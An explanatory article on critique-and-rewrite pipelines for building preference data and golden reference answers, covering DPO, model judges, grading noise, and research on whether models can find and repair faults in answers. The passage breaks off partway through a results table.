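# Critique-and-rewrite pipelines for preference data and the quality of model-written reference answers

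## How preference training works and where rewritten answers enter it

A critique-and-rewrite pipeline makes training data for language models. A model answers a prompt, then the same model or another one writes a critique explaining what is wrong with the answer and how to improve it. A model then uses the critique to rewrite the answer. Developers store the prompt and both answers as a preference pair, with the better answer labelled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". Training on such pairs makes a model favour answers like the chosen ones. Developers sometimes also use the best rewrites as golden references, which are answers they treat as correct or ideal when they train or grade other models.

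All this belongs to post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

### From imitation to comparison

After its first training, a language model can only predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, as a list on a web page would. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with good answers and adjust the model's parameters to make each token of the good answer more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT with about 13,000 prompts, for which a team of about 40 contractors wrote answers by hand (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

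SFT needs someone who can write a good answer, and it gives the model no examples of what to avoid. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that relative judgements of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. For example, someone who could not write a decent sonnet can still pick the better of two. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs. Contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

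To learn from such verdicts, developers need a rule that connects them to a measure of quality. The common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparison. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often one answer beats the other:

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)) = σ(r₁ − r₂)

Here y₁ and y₂ are two answers to the same prompt, r₁ and r₂ are their scores, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. With equal scores, each answer wins half the time. A lead of 1 gives a win rate of 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The win rate depends only on the difference between the scores, so scores of 7 and 6 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 1. The model also cannot represent circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A), though people do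 have them.

A reward model is a neural network that estimates these hidden scores. Developers usually take a language model and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. They then train it on preference pairs with the loss −log σ(r_w − r_l), where r_w is the score of the chosen answer (the winner) and r_l is the score of the rejected answer (the loser). The loss is small when the chosen answer scores much higher than the rejected one and large when the rejected answer scores higher.

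In the classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards higher scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point, because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. Ouyang and colleagues found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters.

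### The DPO loss

RLHF is laborious because it requires training several models and sampling new answers throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to achieve the same goal without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the language model directly on the preference pairs.

The derivation starts from the goal of RLHF: high reward, minus a penalty for leaving the starting model. For any reward function r, one can write down the model that meets this goal best. It is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Turned round, that equation expresses the reward through the model:

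r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward part is Z(x), the rescaling factor, a sum over every possible answer to the prompt that nobody can compute. But Z(x) depends on the prompt alone. Both answers in a pair share a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between their rewards, so Z(x) cancels. What is left is a loss that a developer can compute from two answers and two copies of a model:

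loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l), with r = β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

In this formula, x is the prompt and y is an answer. π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters θ, gives to the whole answer y after the prompt x. π_ref(y|x) is the probability from the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the same model from before DPO began. The logarithm is natural. r now measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability, with r_w its value for the chosen answer and r_l its value for the rejected one. The positive number β sets the scale of r. The smaller β is, the further the model has to move from the reference model to reduce the loss by a given amount.

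Suppose β = 0.1. Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1, both values of r are 0, and the loss is −log σ(0) = −log 0.5 = 0.693. If training raises the log-probability of the chosen answer by 5 and lowers that of the rejected answer by 5, then r_w = 0.5, r_l = −0.5, the gap is 1, and the loss falls to −log σ(1) = 0.313. The chosen answer is now e^5 ≈ 148 times as probable as before. Its probability is still tiny if it is more than a few words long, because it is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens.

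The size of each training step also depends on how the model currently scores the two answers. Rafailov and colleagues derive a weight of σ(r_l − r_w) for each pair, which in this example drops from 0.5 at the start to 0.27 at the end. Pairs that the model already orders correctly by a wide margin have little further effect, and pairs it orders wrongly have the most.

The loss depends only on the gap between the chosen and rejected answers, so it can stay the same even when both become less likely. If the chosen answer's log-probability falls by 5 and the rejected one's falls by 15, the gap is again 1 and the loss again 0.313. Lambert (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, that both probabilities often fall in practice. The lost probability has to go to other answers, which nobody has compared with anything.

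### Who supplies the answers and the labels

The DPO formula does not depend on who wrote the two answers or who chose between them. In the InstructGPT project, people chose. Language models called judges now do much of this work, either by scoring an answer or by picking the better of two.

The most obvious reason to use model labels is cost. Lambert puts a preference label from a person at between one dollar and more than ten, and one from a model at under a cent. At those prices, 100,000 labels cost at least $100,000 from people and less than $1,000 from a model. Models are also faster. They can label overnight what would take a team of contractors weeks, so developers can run the next experiment sooner. In *Lecture 7* of a course based on the textbook, Lambert adds that the switch became possible only with GPT-4-class models, because earlier model-made data was too poor to use for post-training.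 For some material, such as proofs or treatment plans, price hardly matters because few people can judge it and they have other work to do. According to Lambert, human labels tend to be noisy with little bias, while model labels tend to be biased with little noise. Collecting more labels averages out noise but doesn't remove bias.

Answers are on-policy when the model that generated them is also the one that trains on them ("policy" is the reinforcement learning term for the model in training), and off-policy when another model or a person wrote them. On-policy answers contain the mistakes this particular model makes, while off-policy answers can contain things, good or bad, that it would hardly ever produce. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) wanted to improve Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, they report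 that about 80% of the chosen answers in UltraFeedback, a widely used public collection of preference pairs, came from weaker models. If a model's own answers deserve nine out of ten, training on pairs of an eight and a six can make it worse, because the eight was chosen only for being better than the six.

### Selecting a better answer or making one

Developers can get the chosen answer of a pair in two ways. The older is selection, in which they generate several answers to a prompt, have a judge or a reward model compare them, and keep the winner. Rejection sampling uses the same step without pairs, and developers fine-tune a model on only the highest-scoring of its own answers. Selection is simple, and its results are text that a model actually wrote in reply to the prompt. But the chosen answer can't be better than the best one generated. If one answer in ten is good, a batch of four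 contains at least one good answer about 34% of the time. If one in a thousand is good, the figure is 0.4%, and the judge will nearly always be choosing among bad answers.

In revision, the chosen answer is an improved version of the rejected one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues used an answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the rejected one and had a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, rewrite it to produce the chosen one. They wanted the two answers to differ in little besides quality. In one of their examples, the prompt contains a table of five restaurants, three of them in Paris, but the original answer at one point gives the number in Paris as two. The reviser (the model that writes the rewrite) corrected the number and kept the answer's outline. It also added a remark about Paris as a culinary capital that the user didn't need. The researchers had instructed it to make the text more engaging as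 well as more correct, and DPO will reinforce the remark along with the correction.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues went from answer to rewrite in a single step. Gallego (2024), in *Refined Direct Preference Optimization with Synthetic Data for Behavioral Alignment of LLMs*, added a critique before the rewrite, as Anthropic's Constitutional AI had done in 2022. Gallego first prompted a model called Mixtral to list what was harmful, unethical or illegal in its own previous answer, then prompted it to rewrite the answer using that list. The rewrite became the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. In this basic form, no judge compares the two, so the label depends on the assumption that rewriting improves an answer. That assumption sometimes fails. About 18% of the rewrites did not pass a safety check by a second model. Some of those may still have been milder than the originals, so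 18% is not the share of pairs with the wrong label, but it is reason enough to score rewrites before training on them. Gallego did this and used the scores to weaken or reverse the label on doubtful pairs.

The same experiments suggest how much the rejected answer contributes. Gallego trained a small model, OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral 7B, on the rewrites alone with SFT, and its safety score rose from 0.04 to 0.46 out of 1. With plain DPO on the full pairs, it reached 0.94. A second small model, Zephyr 7B, went from 0.03 to 0.40 with SFT and to 0.86 with DPO. Safety is a favourable case because the rejected answers show the behaviour that training is supposed to remove. A model has less to learn from a rejected answer that is only a bit vague.

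### One question through the whole pipeline

In this invented example, a user writes, "The back tyre of my bike is flat again every morning. What should I do?" The developer samples four candidate answers, before any critique or rewriting, and a judge grades each from 1 to 10.

| Candidate | Answer, in brief | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A | Take out the inner tube, pump it up, hold it under water and patch the spot where bubbles rise | 8 |
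| B | Buy a new inner tube and fit it | 6 |
| C | Take the bike to a repair shop | 5 |
| D | Pump the tyre up harder in the evening | 3 |

A pipeline that only selects answers could stop here and pair A with D. The critique-and-rewrite pipeline goes on to have a model critique D, the weak answer. The model writes that a tyre that empties overnight has a leak, that more pressure will not close it, and that the answer should explain how to find the hole, mend it and keep it from coming back.

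The reviser receives the question, candidate D and the critique, and writes: "Your tube probably has a small hole. Take it out, pump it up and hold it under water; bubbles will show you where the hole is. Dry the tube and patch it. Before you put it back, check the inside of the tyre for a thorn or a piece of glass, or you will have another flat tomorrow." The judge gives this version a 9. The developer stores a preference pair with the question as the prompt, the rewrite as the chosen answer and candidate D as the rejected one.

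Candidates B and C go through the same steps, and their rewrites get an 8 and a 7. The rewrite of D therefore has the highest grade of any answer to this question, and the developer makes it the golden reference. Other models may then train to imitate it, or a judge may refer to it while grading their answers.

The rewritten answer is good but incomplete. Tubes also leak at the valve, where a patch usually doesn't help, and the rewrite leaves this out. The critique didn't mention valves, and the judge didn't deduct marks for the omission. If a model later answers "check the valve first", its answer will be compared with a reference that doesn't mention the valve.

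## Producing and grading the candidate answers

The four answers to the bicycle question, with their grades of 8, 6, 5 and 3, form a graded candidate set, which is a set of answers to one prompt, each graded for quality. The later steps depend on the answers varying in quality and on the grades being roughly right. If every candidate is good, a critic has little to fix, and if the grades are wrong, the wrong answers go to the reviser. Developers can get answers of varying quality by sampling several models, sampling one model many times, asking a model for an answer worth a particular grade, or making a good answer worse.

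### Several models and one judge

Using a pool of models of different strengths produces varied answers without further effort. *UltraFeedback* (2023) used such a pool to answer about 60,000 prompts, and a language model graded each answer from 1 to 5 on several aspects, following a written description of each score. A reward model trained on these grades alone was, on average, over 6 percentage points more accurate at predicting human preferences than earlier open reward models. Mixing in other public data added 3.1 points with a single overall score per answer and 4.2 points with separate aspect scores, so the separate scores helped slightly more.

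*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) applied the same idea with stronger models. Tülu 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, published with its data and training code. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) reports that the recipe starts from 271,000 prompts. Models such as Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct write the answers, and GPT-4o scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes the chosen answer, and a lower-scoring one becomes the rejected answer. The scoring cost about $10,000, or 3.7 cents per prompt.

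In the largest Tülu 3 model, the DPO stage raised the length-corrected score from 30.4% to 49.8% on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares answers with GPT-4's. The same stage lowered accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 63.4% to 59.9%. Accuracy rose to 67.3% only after a later stage of training on automatically checked answers. This suggests that training on answers a judge prefers does not always improve a model's mathematics.

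Geng and colleagues ranked answers without a judge. They paired each answer from a 3-billion-parameter model with one from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in the same family and counted the larger model's answer as better. This ranking is wrong for some prompts, but a model trained on these pairs still matched Tülu 3.

### One model, many samples

A developer who wants on-policy candidates repeatedly samples answers from the model being trained. The answers differ because the model draws each token at random from its own probabilities. Raising the temperature setting gives unlikely tokens a better chance of being drawn, which makes the answers differ more.

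They still resemble each other. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues measured the overlap between the two answers in a pair, as the share of all the tokens in either answer that occur in both. It was 39% for two samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 18% for UltraFeedback pairs, whose answers came from other models. High overlap means fewer irrelevant differences, but it probably also means smaller differences in quality, and a weak judge may not see them at all. When Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Just Say What You Want*, had the small model Mistral-7B grade its own answers to the UltraFeedback prompts, more than 80% received a 4 out of 5. Two answers drawn independently from that distribution would both get a 4 at least 64% of the time, leaving the developer with no pair. (A model that grades itself may also favour its own text, which is a separate problem.)

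### Asking for an answer of a stated grade

Xu and colleagues concluded that a small model may be better at writing answers of different quality than at telling them apart. For the chosen answer, they began the prompt with a request for "a top-notch response that merits a perfect score of 10 out of 10". For the rejected answer, they asked for a lower score. They therefore set each grade before the model wrote the answer, and no judge read either answer.

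Their argument for why this should work uses Bayes' theorem:

π(y | x, r) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(−γ (f(x, y) − r)²)

Here f(x, y) is the true quality of answer y to prompt x, r is the requested grade, and γ sets how strictly the model keeps to that grade. The left side is the probability of the answer after the request. A request for a 3 makes answers of quality near 3 more likely and the rest less likely. But the formula assumes that when asked for a 3, the model produces answers centred on a true quality of 3, which is in doubt for a small model. Better evidence comes from a check with a separate reward model, whose average score rose with the requested grade. Even so, an individual answer written to deserve a 3 may turn out better than the one written to deserve a 10, in which case the pair goes into training with the wrong label.

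Xu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B in three rounds, raising the grade of the rejected answers from 3 to 5 to 7 so that the comparisons would get harder as the model improved. One passage in the paper gives the last grade as 9. The model's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 21.5% to 23.4%, 24.2% and 25.9% over the three rounds. With the rejected grade fixed at 3, the final score was 23.7%. When the model judged its own answers, it was 19.7%.

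The method still relies partly on judges, because the starting model had already trained on UltraFeedback's labels. The model also sometimes announced the grade in its answer ("Okay, here is a 10-score answer"), and the researchers had to filter such answers out.

### Making a worse answer on purpose

Another approach starts from a good answer and produces a bad one to pair with it. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) used a better method than simply asking a model for a bad answer. They had a model answer a prompt normally, then write a slightly different prompt and a good answer to that. The second answer is fluent and competent, but it answers the wrong question. For the bicycle prompt, it might be a clear guide to choosing a new back tyre.

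They used these pairs to train a judge. For each of 20,582 prompts, they sampled 15 written judgements and kept one that picked the intended winner. If none did, they dropped the prompt. They then tested the judge on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with known winners. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 75.4% before training. One round of training with directly requested bad answers raised the score to 80.7%, while one round with answers to altered prompts raised it to 83.8%. After five rounds, the second method reached 88.3%. The second method probably worked better because answers written to be bad are bad in obvious ways, so a judge learns little from rejecting them. The filter discards pairs with a wrong label, but it also discards correctly labelled pairs that are too hard for the current judge.

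Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Quark Medical Alignment* (a different team with the same leading surnames), built pairs from user reactions to a medical question-answering system at Alibaba. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a single answer, so a second answer is needed to make a pair. The team trained a model to explain the reaction by listing what was good or bad about the answer, and then to predict whether the user liked it. In a step called reverse modification, another model uses this analysis to rewrite the answer. If the user liked the answer, the rewrite spoils its strengths and the original becomes the chosen one. If the user disliked it, the rewrite repairs its weaknesses and becomes the chosen one, which is effectively a critique followed by a rewrite.

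Both the reactions and the analysis contain errors. In a random sample, the team considered 96% of the likes reasonable but only 76% of the dislikes. The analysing model predicted the reaction correctly 61% of the time, so some rewrites probably fix a fault other than the one that bothered the user.

The team then compared pairs that contained a real user reaction with purely synthetic pairs. It reports 92% accuracy for the first kind and 83% for the second, and attributes the difference to the real user feedback. The paper does not define accuracy here and says only that a language model judge validated all the pairs, so the figures are most likely the share of pairs in which a check agreed with the intended order. They are not rates of medical correctness. The printed counts (92 to 8 and 83 to 17) suggest about 100 pairs of each kind. With samples that small, the 95% interval for the difference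 runs from about zero to 18 points.

Length could have helped the judge in the pairs built from liked answers, where the original was apparently always longer than its spoiled version, averaging 650 against 400. But accuracy was also about 92% in the pairs built from disliked answers, where the two versions were about equally long, so length can't be the whole explanation.

### What a grade means

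A grade can be absolute or relative. An absolute grade, such as an UltraFeedback score, places an answer on a scale that is supposed to mean the same thing for every prompt. A relative grade, the only kind a preference pair keeps, records just that one answer was judged better than another.

So a chosen answer can be worse than what the model being trained already writes. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues estimated that about 80% of UltraFeedback's chosen answers came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They judged model strength by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous answers. These ratings compare models overall, and a weaker model sometimes writes the better answer to a particular prompt, so the share of chosen answers that are worse than what Llama would have written is unknown.

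An experiment by Geng and colleagues shows that the weakness is real all the same. They removed from UltraFeedback every answer by a model near or above the level of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then trained the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the chosen answers that remained. Its average over eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 56.1. (DPO on the same pairs did no such damage, because it learns from the difference between the answers.)

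Developers can guard against this by including the trained model's own answers among the candidates, as Lambert and colleagues did for Tülu 3. If one of these gets the highest grade, the developer at least knows that the other models produced nothing better for that prompt.

### Thresholds and noisy grades

Thresholds then determine what happens to each graded candidate. A pipeline might keep answers graded 7 or higher, rewrite those graded at least 2 but below 7, and drop those below 2 as beyond repair. In the bicycle example, it would keep A and rewrite B, C and D.

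Judges make random errors, which matter most near the threshold. Suppose the grade is the answer's true quality plus a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. An answer whose true quality is 7.5 will then fall below the threshold of 7 about 31% of the time, compared with about 2% for an answer whose true quality is 9. The reviser will change good answers graded below the threshold even though they have little wrong with them, while weak answers graded above it stay in the set and may end up as chosen answers. Answers just above the threshold also tend to be worse than their grades, since some are there only because the error raised their grade. Averaging four independent gradings would halve the error's standard deviation and cut the 31% to 16%.

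Pairs are even less reliable because both grades contain errors. Under the same assumptions, a judge puts two answers in the wrong order about 24% of the time when their true grades differ by 1, and about 2% of the time when they differ by 3. Developers can store only pairs whose grades differ by a minimum amount, but they then lose the subtle comparisons.

The medical data from Quark is consistent with this. The reward model separated better from worse answers with nearly 90% accuracy when its scores were above 0.8 or below 0.2, but was noticeably less accurate between 0.4 and 0.6. Some of the difficulty comes from the answers, since medical experts saw no clear difference in about half of the pairs they compared. Most reward-model training discards such ties. The Quark team added 500 of them to 3,500 pairs from longer conversations, and accuracy on such conversations rose from 76.7% to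 79.6%. With 1,000 ties it fell to 74.6%, so either only a narrow range of tie counts helps or some of the change is due to chance.

### Repairing the prompt instead of the answer

Sometimes all the candidates score badly because the prompt is flawed. If a user asks for a summary of "the article below" but includes no article, critiquing the answers won't produce the summary. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) used a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters to sample 16 answers to each of 1,500 UltraFeedback prompts. A reward model scored the best of the 16 at an average of 0.150 for well-written prompts and 0.128 for poor ones, and the worst at 0.092 and 0.063, respectively.

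Their remedy works on the prompt before any pair exists:

1. The model in training writes two answers, and a reward model scores both.
2. If the lower score is under 0.13, GPT-4o grades the prompt on seven points, including clarity, completeness and whether anyone could answer it, and explains each grade.
3. GPT-4o rewrites the prompt using those comments, and the model answers again. The loop runs up to three times.
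4. The higher-scoring answer to the final prompt becomes the chosen one.

On 32,000 prompts, this raised the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score of the DPO-trained Llama model from 11.9% to 18.8%. Rewriting the answers with Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and revises its own text, gave 11.8%, and filtering the original data by reward gave 9.0%. The two extra calls to GPT-4o cost about $0.0026 per prompt, or $83 for the whole set.

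The size of the gain depends on the setting. The same reward model had selected the prompts and labelled the pairs. When a different one labelled the pairs, the score rose only from 11.7% to 13.9%, and the win rate on a second benchmark, MT-Bench, fell by a point. When the model produced new training data every round, the AlpacaEval 2 score improved by 0.3 to 0.7 points.

It is also unclear how selective the threshold is. Lee and colleagues describe 0.13 both as the level that the top 30% of answers reach and as the level at which about 30% of prompts need repair. If the first is true, at least 70% of prompts need repair, because one answer below the threshold is enough to trigger it. The average lower score before repair was 0.100, which fits the first description better. The majority of three human annotators agreed with the decision to repair or not in 76.7% of 30 examples. DPO did best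 with the threshold around 0.13. SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, got worse at higher thresholds, and the researchers suspect that too much repair makes the answers less varied.

Human reviewers found that 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the original task. But even faithful rewrites remove examples of incomplete requests from the data. People will still forget to attach the article, and a model trained only on rewritten prompts gets no practice in asking for it.

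## Whether a model can find what is wrong with an answer

After grading, the pipeline passes the weaker candidates to a critic, a model that writes a critique of each one. To write a useful critique, the critic has to notice that an answer is faulty and locate the fault. The reviser then has to repair it. A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

### One false date

In this invented example, a user asks why we have leap years, and a model answers: "The Earth takes about 365.24 days to go round the Sun, so a calendar of 365 days slips by nearly a quarter of a day each year. Adding a day every four years slightly overcorrects. In 1682, Pope Gregory XIII therefore decreed that century years would be leap years only if they were divisible by 400." Everything in the answer is right except the year, which should be 1582.

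A critic detects the fault if it reports an error in this answer and none in a version with the correct year. It locates the fault if it points to the date. The reviser only has to copy the year if the critique gives it as 1582, but has to supply the correct year itself if the critique just says to check it.

A critic that has learned the wrong year will miss the error. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model's feedback to itself cannot supply information the model lacks. The critic still has to write a critique, so it may ask for a friendlier opening and an example, and a judge may then grade the rewrite higher than the original even though it still gives the year as 1682. DPO teaches a model little about an error that both answers share, but a model trained to imitate the rewrite as a golden reference learns the wrong year.

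Researchers can test error location separately by telling a model that its answer is wrong and asking only where the error is. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the model to give the number of the first faulty step without solving the problem again. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) reports that models locate their errors more accurately when their reasoning is divided into distinct steps than when it is continuous text. Larger models also matched the reference error locations more often. Three Claude models produced those reference locations, so some may be wrong.

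### RefineBench

In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025, not the team that repaired prompts) measured how much models improve their answers with and without help. They collected 1,000 problems in 11 domains, nearly half of them in mathematics and statistics. Others include essay questions from the California bar exam and from South Korean universities. Each problem has a checklist of yes-or-no questions, 9.9 on average. Language models drafted most of the checklists from reference answers, and the researchers corrected them. Experts accepted 96.1% of a sample of 854 checklist items. GPT-4.1 marked the answers, and an answer passed only if it met every item on its checklist.

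The team gave 34 models five turns each, counting the first answer. In the unaided condition, they told each model to keep refining its answer, or to stop if nothing was left to improve. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but its pass rate rose by only 1.8 points, from 29.5% to 31.3%. DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points, and no model gained more than 2.6. Although Gemini's pass rate rose, the average share of checklist items it met fell from 72.5% to 71.4%, so it completed some answers that were nearly right and made others worse.

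In the guided condition, the researchers turned each failed item into an instruction, so that "Does the response…?" became "The response should…". Claude Opus 4.1's score rose from 18.7% to 98.4%. The paper states that most large models passed 90%, but in its results only 11 of the 34 did, nine of them proprietary reasoning models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering). GPT-5 reached 79.0%, and Llama-3.1-405B, a very large open model, reached 64.9%.

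The contrast between the two conditions makes models look worse at finding faults than they are, because the guided feedback names the items that the judge then grades. A model given this feedback can add the missing items one by one without understanding why the answer was weak. Many of the faults are probably also omissions, which a model can't notice unless it knows the grading criteria.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues showed two models the whole checklist but did not tell them which items they had failed. The table shows pass rates in per cent.

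| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, unaided | Fifth turn, with whole checklist | Fifth turn, with failed items named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 75.8 | 94.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 4.7 | 4.6 | 48.2 | 69.7 |

For Gemini, the checklist alone closed 44.5 of the 63.4 points between the unaided and the guided result. Most of its trouble therefore came from working out what a complete answer should contain, rather than from checking an answer against a known list. A developer can help the critic by giving it explicit criteria for each prompt, but the criteria have to be complete. When models received only half of the checklist as feedback, they dealt with those items and still struggled with the rest.

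The strict pass mark also makes the scores sensitive to errors by the judge, GPT-4.1, which agreed with experts 90% of the time. If it wrongly failed one item in ten at random, a perfect answer would pass a ten-item checklist only 35% of the time. The guided scores near 98% show that it wrongly failed items less often than that when answers addressed them directly, but it may have done so more often with unaided answers.

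Newer models have superseded all 34. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, tested only how well some of the newer ones repair a draft. A program checked each draft for things it could count or match, such as the number of words or a required word in a set position, and reported every remaining violation. Models had up to eight revisions. Averaged over three kinds of task, GPT-5.6 Sol met all the constraints in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. The weakest of the 19 models, Qwen3 1.7B, met them all in 17.4%.

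Size explained only part of the difference. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 75.8% of cases and the much larger Qwen3 32B in 56.0%. In failed runs, the model often repeated an earlier draft word for word. The results show that the best current models can repair almost any mechanical fault of this kind once a program has described it exactly. But developers often use small models as revisers, and some of those fail even with a perfect critique. The experiment also doesn't show how well the newest models find false facts, which such a program cannot report.

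### The dispute over self-correction

The 2023 results of Self-Refine, reprinted in *Beyond Output Critique* (2026), show that models gained a lot from revising their own answers on tasks such as reversing the sentiment of a text, and almost nothing on mathematics. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that revision could make answers worse. They had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, two rounds of this lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 95.5% to 89.0% and Llama-2-70B's from 62.0% to 36.5%.

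Earlier experiments had shown gains because the researchers used the correct answers to decide when to stop. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4 rose to 97.5%. A model that stops as soon as it is right can't spoil a correct answer. Without that protection, the result depends on two rates:

new accuracy = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

Revision raises accuracy only if f/b is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is the share of answers that are right at first, b is the share of right answers that revision spoils, and f is the share of wrong answers that it fixes. At GPT-4's starting accuracy of 95.5%, revision must be over 21 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. If only 20% of the answers are right at first, it need only be more than a quarter as likely. This is a good reason to grade candidates first and send only the weak ones to the critic.

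Huang and colleagues also found that some gains came from the prompts. In a task where a text had to include given concepts, the Self-Refine prompts raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1 in their rerun. But the instruction to include every concept was clearer in the feedback prompt than in the first one. With a clearer first prompt, the model scored 81.8 before any revision, and revision lowered this to 75.1. As with the RefineBench checklist, a better description of the task helped more than asking the model to revise.

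Later work is less pessimistic. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, planted errors in models' reasoning and found that a range of open models often corrected them as they continued. Planted errors may be easier to catch, however, because the model would not have made them itself. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) still describes the ability of reasoning models to detect their own mistakes as "intrinsically weak". It also identifies a direction in the models' internal activity linked to this ability. Strengthening that direction improved both error detection and final accuracy, which suggests that the models have some ability to detect errors that they don't fully use.

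### Faults left out and faults made up

A model may also detect flaws that its critiques leave out. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to summarise texts, estimate whether a summary had a flaw, write critiques and revise. They then chose the better of two summaries using either the model's estimate of whether each had a flaw or people's ratings of how serious the flaws named in the model's critiques were. The estimates led to better choices, and their advantage did not shrink in larger models. On addition and reading-comprehension questions, the critiques did better. The researchers note that the estimates may partly rest on style, since a model could learn whose summaries tend to have flaws without finding any flaw.

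The model's critiques still helped people, who found deliberately planted flaws in summaries 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% of the time without them. But rewrites based on a critique were better than rewrites made without one only when the model sampled several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. With a similar amount of computation, sampling several rewrites without a critique and keeping the best seemed to work better still. A developer should therefore test whether the critique step improves rewrites enough to justify the extra computation.

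In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4-family model, to review code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT-written code, described each bug, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and the team used the rankings to train CriticGPT with RLHF. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they could tell whether a critique had found it. CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than contractors did when reviewing code without help.

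It also reported more bugs that did not exist. Critics that made more claims caught more real bugs but also invented more false ones. The team could adjust this balance but did not know which balance was best for training. In a critique-and-rewrite pipeline, an invented fault can add an error to a correct answer. If the critic wrongly objects to the rule about century years in the leap-year answer, a reviser that follows the critique will replace a true sentence with a false one.

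McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, contractors agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. Contractors who had just read a critique may also have been easier to persuade that an answer was flawed.

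### Training a critic on the rewrites it leads to

CriticGPT needed people to plant bugs and rank critiques. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, replaced them with a model judge that never reads the critique. Their method, Refinement-oriented Critique Optimization (RCO), rewards a critique according to how often its rewrites beat the original answer. They call this reward critique utility (CU):

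CU(c | y₀, x) = P(y beats y₀) ≈ (1/M) Σⱼ PS(yⱼ, y₀)

Here x is the prompt, y₀ is the original answer, c is the critique, and y is a rewrite based on that critique. M is the number of rewrites sampled, and yⱼ is one of them. The preference score PS is 1 if the judge prefers the rewrite, 0.5 for a tie, and 0 if it prefers the original.

Yu and colleagues sampled four critiques of each answer and five rewrites from each critique. The judge, Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, compared every rewrite with the original twice, once in each order, to cancel any position bias. A critique whose rewrites win seven of the ten comparisons, tie one and lose two has a utility of 0.75. With 8,000 original answers, this takes 320,000 comparisons for each critic.

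RCO uses the same form of training objective as the one behind DPO, with critique utility as the reward. It estimates the rescaling factor Z from the four sampled critiques instead of cancelling it. This trains the critic to give more probability to critiques with higher utility.

For each critic, the table gives the percentage of rewrites that GPT-4 preferred to the original answer, and the percentage accuracy of the rewritten answers on two mathematics tests. The comparison method trained a critic with DPO on a judge's preferences between the critiques themselves.

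| Critic | Critique utility, all tasks | GSM8K accuracy | MATH accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original answers) | – | 42.1 | 17.1 |
| None (rewritten without a critique) | 72.6 | 54.4 | 22.9 |
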